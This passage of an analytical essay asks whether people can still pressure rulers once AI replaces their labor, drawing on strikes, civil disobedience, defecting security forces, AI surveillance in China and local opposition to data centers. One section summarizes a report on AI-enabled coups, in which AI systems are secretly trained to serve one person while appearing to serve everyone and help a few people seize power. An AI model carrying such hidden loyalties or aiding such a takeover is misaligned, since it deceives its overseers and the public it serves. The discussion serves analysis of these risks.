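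The result offers limited encouragement to peaceful protesters. Eibl and Hertog excluded brief protests because they expected rulers to make lasting changes only in response to permanent organizations. The effect appeared for left-wing movements but not for the small group of religious and right-wing ones, perhaps because only the left demanded that the government share its wealth. In Oman, the threat came from armed rebels. Movements also do not arise at random, and they may have arisen in countries that would have expanded their schools anyway. Eibl and Hertog reduced this risk by checking that schooling and health had followed similar paths before the movements arose.

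These findings still count against the idea that rulers look after only the people whose work they need. The Dhofar rebels had little economic leverage over Sultan Said, but they could threaten his rule. That threat got Omanis schools and clinics but not control of the government. The government could provide generous welfare and keep control of the oil money, whereas giving Omanis more political power would have meant giving up that control.

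### The workers an oil state still needed

Iran's revolution of 1978–79 shows how dangerous a small workforce can be to a government that depends on oil revenue. In the fall of 1978, about 37,000 oil workers went on strike, roughly one in every thousand Iranians. Within weeks, production fell from about 6 million barrels a day to 1.5 million. The lost output was worth nearly $60 million a day at the time, or about $1,600 per striker. The government offered higher pay, but the strikers also wanted political prisoners released and martial law lifted. The army forced some of them back to work, but a second strike in December stopped exports, and the shah left the country in January.

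Oil workers were only one part of the revolution. Millions of people had marched, shopkeepers and civil servants had stopped work, and some soldiers had deserted. But the oil strike deprived the government of the income that was supposed to make it independent of its people. The oil workers had position power, as defined earlier, because a small number of them could cause great disruption by stopping work.

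A similar strike failed in Venezuela. In December 2002, managers and workers at the state oil company stopped work to force President Hugo Chávez from office. Production collapsed for a time, but Chávez kept the army's support, dismissed about 18,000 employees and restored much of the output with the remaining staff. The strike was enormously expensive for the government, but Chávez would have lost the presidency by conceding, and he had enough money to outlast the strikers.

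Rulers can also make oil workers easier to replace. Gulf states employ large numbers of foreigners, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. A government that lived on AI revenue might need even fewer people, but any workers who kept its power stations and data centers running could threaten it by striking, as Iran's oil workers did. Everyone else would have to rely on those workers or find a way to apply pressure that did not depend on work.

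### Whether concessions last

A ruler who builds schools because he fears being overthrown could close them once that threat is gone. This commitment problem is a serious objection to treating Oman as a reason for optimism about AI. AI may remove the threat if surveillance finds organizers before they attract followers and autonomous weapons defeat an armed uprising. On this view, autocracies are unlikely to keep sharing their wealth, so people need a working democracy before AI replaces most of their labor.

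The history of welfare gives some reason to doubt that rulers would cut it so easily. Eibl and Hertog find that the gains appeared gradually and were still there 15 years after the threat began. Oman's left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government was still providing generous services in 2023. They also cite research suggesting that welfare programs tend to perpetuate themselves, partly because cutting one gives opponents a cause to rally around.

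That explanation assumes that opponents can still rally. Suppose that cutting a welfare program would save a ruler $1 billion and that a successful revolt would cost him the equivalent of $50 billion. If the cut has a 5% chance of provoking such a revolt, its expected cost is $2.5 billion, so he leaves the program alone. If surveillance reduces the chance to 1%, the expected cost falls to $0.5 billion, so he makes the cut. Welfare could therefore last for decades without an active rebellion, then end once rebellion became nearly impossible.

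Oman's government still had reason to worry about unrest after the rebels of the 1970s were gone. In 2011, protesters in the industrial port of Sohar and other towns demanded jobs and an end to corruption, and Sultan Qaboos promised to create 50,000 jobs. Welfare in Oman outlasted the movement that won it, but Omanis could still form another movement, so the case does not show that welfare would last if they couldn't.

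Some protections for welfare do not depend on a revolt. Teachers, doctors and officials have an interest in keeping the programs that employ them, and some of them advise the ruler. Many rulers also care about their reputations, and people who grew up with free schools regard them as normal. The first of these protections would weaken if AI systems did most of the teaching and administration.

AI might also make welfare so cheap that a ruler would have little reason to cut it. A ruler who spent half of the government's revenue on supporting the population would save a lot by stopping, but one who spent 1% might not think the saving was worth the trouble. The ruler could still withhold welfare as a punishment, for instance from people who protested.

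The two sides disagree more about whether people could still threaten their rulers than about how rulers have behaved. Eibl and Hertog studied governments that had to rely on informers, police and soldiers to suppress a movement, any of whom could have helped it instead. If governments still need such people, welfare has some protection even when the public has no economic leverage.

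## Civil disobedience and refusal by police, soldiers and officials

Civil disobedience is open, deliberate and usually nonviolent lawbreaking in protest against a law or policy. It may persuade other citizens that the policy is unjust, make the policy too expensive to enforce, or, where the government relies on police and soldiers, test whether they will obey orders. People without jobs can take part. But persuading citizens helps only if they have political power, and putting pressure on the authorities helps only if enforcement is expensive or the enforcers might hesitate.

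### Breaking the law to persuade the majority

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or policy. Those who disobey appeal to a sense of justice they think most citizens share. They accept arrest and punishment to show they are sincere and still respect the legal system as a whole. Rawls had in mind a nearly just society, where the majority may feel ashamed when it sees how it treats a minority.

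In May 1963, thousands of Black schoolchildren in Birmingham, Alabama, marched without a permit. Police arrested hundreds of them and turned dogs and fire hoses on others, and newspapers around the world printed the photographs. A month later, President John F. Kennedy proposed the bill that became the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The children had no jobs or votes, but they reached people who could vote. The campaign combined this persuasion with economic pressure. Black customers were boycotting the downtown stores, and worried merchants helped negotiate a settlement.

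Rawls thought people should normally challenge economic policy through ordinary politics rather than civil disobedience, unless it attacked their basic liberties. His reason was that most citizens can see that denying a minority the vote is unjust, but find it harder to judge whether taxes and incomes are fair. On this view, people who lost their jobs to machines would have a weak case for breaking the law to get a larger share of the profits, but a strong one if the government took away their vote. Other citizens might be more sympathetic than Rawls, especially if most of them had also lost their jobs.

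Protesters without power gain little by appealing to a majority that has no power either. A government that holds no real elections can ignore the indignation of most of its citizens, unless the indignant include the people who carry out its orders.

### Breaking the law to make it unenforceable

The American political scientist Gene Sharp focused more on what rulers need than on how they might be shamed. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that rulers have no power of their own. Their power comes from other people's labor, skills, property, habits of obedience, willingness to punish and respect for the rulers' authority, and people can withdraw all of these. Brecher (2025), in *Social Strike for Social Self-Defense*, quotes Gandhi making the same point: "even the most powerful cannot rule without the cooperation of the ruled."

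Machines could supply much of what Gene Sharp says rulers depend on their subjects for, including labor, skills and some of the punishment of people who disobey. People could still stop respecting the ruler's authority, but this would matter less if the factories and police drones kept running.

Mass refusal can overload the authorities, as it did with Britain's poll tax, a flat-rate local tax that reached England and Wales in 1990. Millions of people did not pay, and councils and courts struggled with the cases. Students and many unemployed people owed a fifth of the tax, so people without jobs could refuse too. In 1991, the government announced that it would abolish the tax, partly because of the refusal. There had also been a riot in London, and Conservative members of Parliament feared losing their seats.

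Suppose a million people refuse to pay a $100 charge. If officials and courts spend $300 on each case, the government spends $300 million to collect $100 million. If an automated system can find each person, decide the case and take the money for $5, the government spends $5 million. R, the cost of suppressing the refusal in the leverage condition, is then 60 times smaller, even though the same number of people refuse. A state that paid everyone's income could deduct the charge from the next payment. British councils could already recover unpaid poll tax from some people's benefits.

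Sharp's theory also applies poorly when rulers do not need the people they mistreat. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, suggested that such people have to work through others whom the ruler does need. Albanians in Kosovo tried to resist without such help for much of the 1990s. Serbia's government, under Slobodan Milošević, wanted the territory more than their work, and had dismissed most of those who held state jobs. They boycotted Serbian elections and ran their own schools and clinics, but won few concessions. An armed movement then grew, and in 1999 NATO bombed Serbia until Serbian forces withdrew from Kosovo.

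### When the enforcers refuse

Milošević fell the next year, after losing an election and refusing to accept the result. Brecher describes how police set up roadblocks on the highways into Belgrade with orders to shoot, then abandoned them when they saw the size of the convoys. Half a million people gathered in the city, and riot police began to run away or join them. This time Milošević needed Serbian police to attack other Serbs, who could have been their relatives. The refusals were not the only reason he fell, since the war had already weakened him and coal miners had gone on strike.

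When police officers, soldiers and officials refuse to carry out orders, they withhold work that the ruler still needs, so they may have leverage even if nobody else's work matters. The decision to refuse is theirs, but civil disobedience by the public can give them a reason to do it.

The sociologist Sharon Nepstad compared six uprisings of the late 20th century in *Nonviolent Revolutions* (2011). Those in the Philippines, Chile and East Germany succeeded, while those in China, Panama and Kenya failed. She concluded that the behavior of the security forces was the most important difference between the successes and the failures. In the Philippines in 1986, senior officers abandoned the dictator Ferdinand Marcos after a fraudulent election, and more than a million people surrounded their camps to protect them. Troops sent to attack the camps turned back.

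Larger comparisons show the same pattern. Stephan and Chenoweth estimated in 2008 that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when security forces defected. This figure makes sense only as a ratio of odds, because a probability above about 2% cannot rise 46-fold. If a campaign had a 20% chance of success without defections, multiplying its odds by 46 would raise that chance to 92%.

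The estimate probably overstates the effect of defections. Soldiers have good reason to change sides when a ruler already seems likely to fall, so some defections result from a campaign's success rather than causing it. Brecher, who wants Americans to use such tactics, also picks cases in which the tactics worked. The evidence is still strong enough to conclude that rulers rarely survive if most of their forces abandon them.

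A few refusals may not be enough. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced and imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order. In the leverage condition, the substitution share s was close to 1 because other units could do the work. Partial defection can also lead to war. In a 2013 article, Nepstad compared Egypt, where the army abandoned the president, with Bahrain, where it stayed loyal, and Syria, where it split and civil war followed.

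Enforcers can help defeat an order merely by carrying it out slowly. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Citizens crowded around the building, and members who got inside voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after his declaration. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who had given the parliament time to vote by carrying out their orders halfheartedly.

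Officials can frustrate a ruler without facing a crowd. When right-wing soldiers seized Berlin in 1920 and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, civil servants refused to work for him and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days. But a general strike had also shut down the city, so nobody can say whether or how quickly the officials would have defeated him without it.

### The argument that machines will not refuse

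People who think AI could remove this check make roughly the following argument:

1. Rulers need many people to watch, arrest and fight others on their behalf.
2. These people sometimes refuse, and rulers who expect refusal are more cautious.
3. AI systems, robots and drones will be able to do the same work.
4. The machines will obey whoever controls them.
5. No other check will replace human refusal.

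The history of failed crackdowns supports the first two premises, although many soldiers have obeyed terrible orders. Whether machines can do the work depends on the task, and surveillance is the furthest along. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites a 2019 index in which at least 75 of 176 countries already used AI for surveillance, 64 of them with facial recognition. A state once needed many informers and analysts to follow its citizens, and how much they could read or watch limited how many people it could follow.

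The best evidence on whether such surveillance prevents unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of local government purchases. After unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly in the following three months. Comparing unrest in places with more and less of this AI would therefore be misleading.

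The researchers used the weather instead, because when there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder or rain affect whether it also breaks out in a particular place. They found that weather favorable to unrest had less effect where the police had already acquired more facial-recognition AI. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount of AI cut the effect by about a quarter, and the same increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half.

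Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks. The second result makes it less likely that the places with more police AI were simply better governed. But the police chose where to use AI, so some other difference between these places could explain part of the result. The estimates are also imprecise, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Police AI could prevent a quarter of local incidents without making a revolution impossible.

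In the study, police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. A desk officer can refuse to pass on a name, but makes that decision without facing a crowd. The companies that won these police contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so governments elsewhere may be able to buy similar systems.

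Replacing soldiers with machines is more speculative. The American military's Replicator initiative set out to field thousands of autonomous systems, but occupying a city without people would also require machines that can search buildings, guard prisoners and tell protesters from passersby. A ruler who cared little about mistakes could do without some of these abilities, so automated repression may arrive before automated policing that anyone would want.

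*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that people planning a coup have always needed others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. A head of state might insist on military AI that obeys him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone at an AI developer could also give systems secret loyalties, training them to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. A few people with sole access to the most capable systems could use them to plan, hack and develop weapons while potential opponents fell behind.

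Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, but these scenarios show how the people at an AI company who control its systems' behavior could gain power over an army without commanding it. The danger therefore doesn't come only from a state deciding to replace its soldiers.

### Maintenance, supply and machines that refuse

Automated forces still need people to repair the drones, deliver fuel and run the power stations. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* accepts this but argues that a government that needs far fewer people has fewer who can refuse.

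A crackdown that depends on fewer people can be much less likely to meet a refusal. Suppose it needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing regardless of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 88%. If it needs only two commanders, the chance falls to 19%. In practice, people watch one another before deciding, so refusals tend to come together or not at all. A ruler can also screen two people for loyalty much more carefully than 20,000 soldiers, and can pay each of them far more.

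On the other hand, each remaining person could stop more by refusing. A technician who maintains every drone in a region has the kind of position power that Iran's oil workers had in 1978. That power would last until machines could do the maintenance or the ruler trained enough substitutes. Technicians may also work far from the people the drones are attacking and might not know what their repairs are for.

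A more ambitious reply is that machines could refuse unlawful orders themselves. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them to break it. Forethought makes similar recommendations and adds outside checks for secret loyalties. It also recommends that armies prevent any one person from controlling their AI, for example by buying from several developers.

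Such machines might be better than soldiers at refusing orders, since they would have no families to threaten and no pensions to lose. In Dragu and Polborn's model, officials had to guess whether their colleagues would also refuse, but identical AI systems should all behave the same way. This uniformity is also a weakness, because an army of identical systems would all obey if somebody secretly changed their instructions, whereas a general who wants to corrupt 20,000 soldiers has to persuade a great many of them.

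The law may not help either, because rulers can change it, as France's rulers did in 1850 to take the vote from millions of men. A machine told to obey the courts would need a rule for what to do when the government replaced the judges, and human officials disagree about that too. Somebody must also be able to correct a system that refuses lawful orders by mistake, and that person could use the same power to stop it from refusing unlawful ones.

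The fifth premise, that nothing else will replace human refusal, is therefore plausible but not inevitable. Engineers could in principle design machines to refuse orders, but a government has to want this, or voters have to insist on it, before the machines replace people. Rulers who already want absolute loyalty have no reason to buy machines that can refuse.

### What automated production would still need from the public

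An economy that needed no workers would still need land and other resources. Data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems, need large sites, huge amounts of electricity and often water for cooling. Their owners also need building permits and courts to protect their property. As residents and voters, people can withhold some of these even if they lose their jobs.

In the United States, residents have begun to do so on a large scale, almost entirely by lawful means. They speak at planning meetings, collect signatures, sue developers and campaign for or against local politicians. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026.

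Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counts the projects affected in the first quarter in *Q1 2026*. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports a third-quarter count by the climate company Relae, and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives the value of the investment halted in that quarter.

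| Quarter of 2026 | Projects | Planned investment | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Second | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Third | 16 | $64 billion | Canceled |

The table's third-quarter count leaves out delays, so it does not show that opposition is fading. By Relae's measure, cancellations attributed to community opposition more than doubled from seven in the third quarter of 2025.

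These figures overstate how much AI development the public has stopped. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) found that an earlier Data Center Watch report included projects that local groups had not opposed, and some that developers had proposed again nearby. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), power limits and shortages of grid equipment also hold projects up. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators, notes that companies usually cancel while they are still acquiring land or seeking zoning approval. In the cases it describes, they had built nothing, so they had not yet spent most of the billions of dollars in the table.

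The leverage condition helps explain both the successes and the limits. For a developer, s is the share of the loss it can avoid by building elsewhere. If one town refuses and 50 others would accept, s is close to 1, and the refusal protects the town without slowing the industry much. If most of the 50 also refuse, moving becomes harder, and each town that still accepts can demand more. A town is in a much stronger position before construction than after, because the developer does not yet know what else it would have to give up.

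Opponents have started to close off other sites. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local governments that restrict data centers before anyone proposes one. In August, Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium on data center construction after developers approached neighboring communities. Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply. New York's governor launched the first statewide moratorium on very large new data centers, and 17 measures related to data centers advanced toward the ballot around the country. Earlier in the year, Maine's House had come within one vote of a statewide ban.

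Local refusal still depends on legal backing. Lichtenberg (2026) gives the example of Saline, Michigan, where a $16 billion data center went ahead weeks after a vote against it. The developer had sued over the refusal to rezone the land, and the township had settled. Higher levels of government can also override local ones. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers and open federal land to them. A government that took away towns' zoning power would remove most of this leverage without needing anyone's labor, although it would have to answer to angry voters if it held elections.

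Many opponents of data centers object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, not to AI itself. The Uptime Institute cites a Politico poll of American voters in which a $10 rise in monthly energy bills would halve support for a nearby data center. A developer can pay for its own power lines or use less water, so C, the cost of conceding, may be low. People could win such demands repeatedly and still have no say in who controls AI or how its profits are distributed. A town that demanded a share of those profits would give developers more reason to build elsewhere.

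Even so, this is the best current example of leverage that does not come from work. A retired person can do as much at a zoning hearing as a software engineer can. Owners would still need land under full automation, and buying more robots would not provide it. They could build in remote places or abroad, but a remote site still needs roads and power lines, and a foreign one needs another government's consent.

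### Blocking the door at OpenAI

Opponents of AI companies have also broken the law. In February 2025, members of the group Stop AI chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat in front of them, according to the Human Rights Research Center's *AI Safety Protester Jailed*. They wanted to stop the company from trying to build AI far more capable than people. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, was a retired teacher, so she could not strike.

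Her protest fits Rawls's account in most respects, since she acted in public, harmed nobody and stood trial. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that she was willing to go to jail if that helped spread the group's warnings. But blocking a door also stops people from going to work, whether or not it persuades them. Rawls had in mind clear, existing injustices, whereas Stop AI was trying to prevent a disaster that many people doubt will happen.

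A jury convicted a woman protesting AI of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. The jury did not accept that fear of AI justified breaking the law, the Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported. She began a 14-day sentence in August 2026, and Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) calls her the first person jailed for protesting AI.

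The blockade lasted a few hours and had little effect on OpenAI's work, because the company's models run in data centers far from its front door. The case got attention in several countries, as Kaufmyn wanted, but there is no evidence that it changed many people's minds. Other activists were not deterred. Thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours on August 10 before police removed them (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

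Both protests also show that an AI company still needs other people. OpenAI relied on police officers to clear its doors, and on a public prosecutor and 12 jurors to punish someone who had blocked them. Any of those people could have refused. The jurors could have acquitted Kaufmyn if they had shared her fears, and companies would find it harder to keep protesters away if juries kept acquitting them. OpenAI could replace the officers with security robots, but it could replace the jurors only if the law allowed a machine to decide who was guilty.
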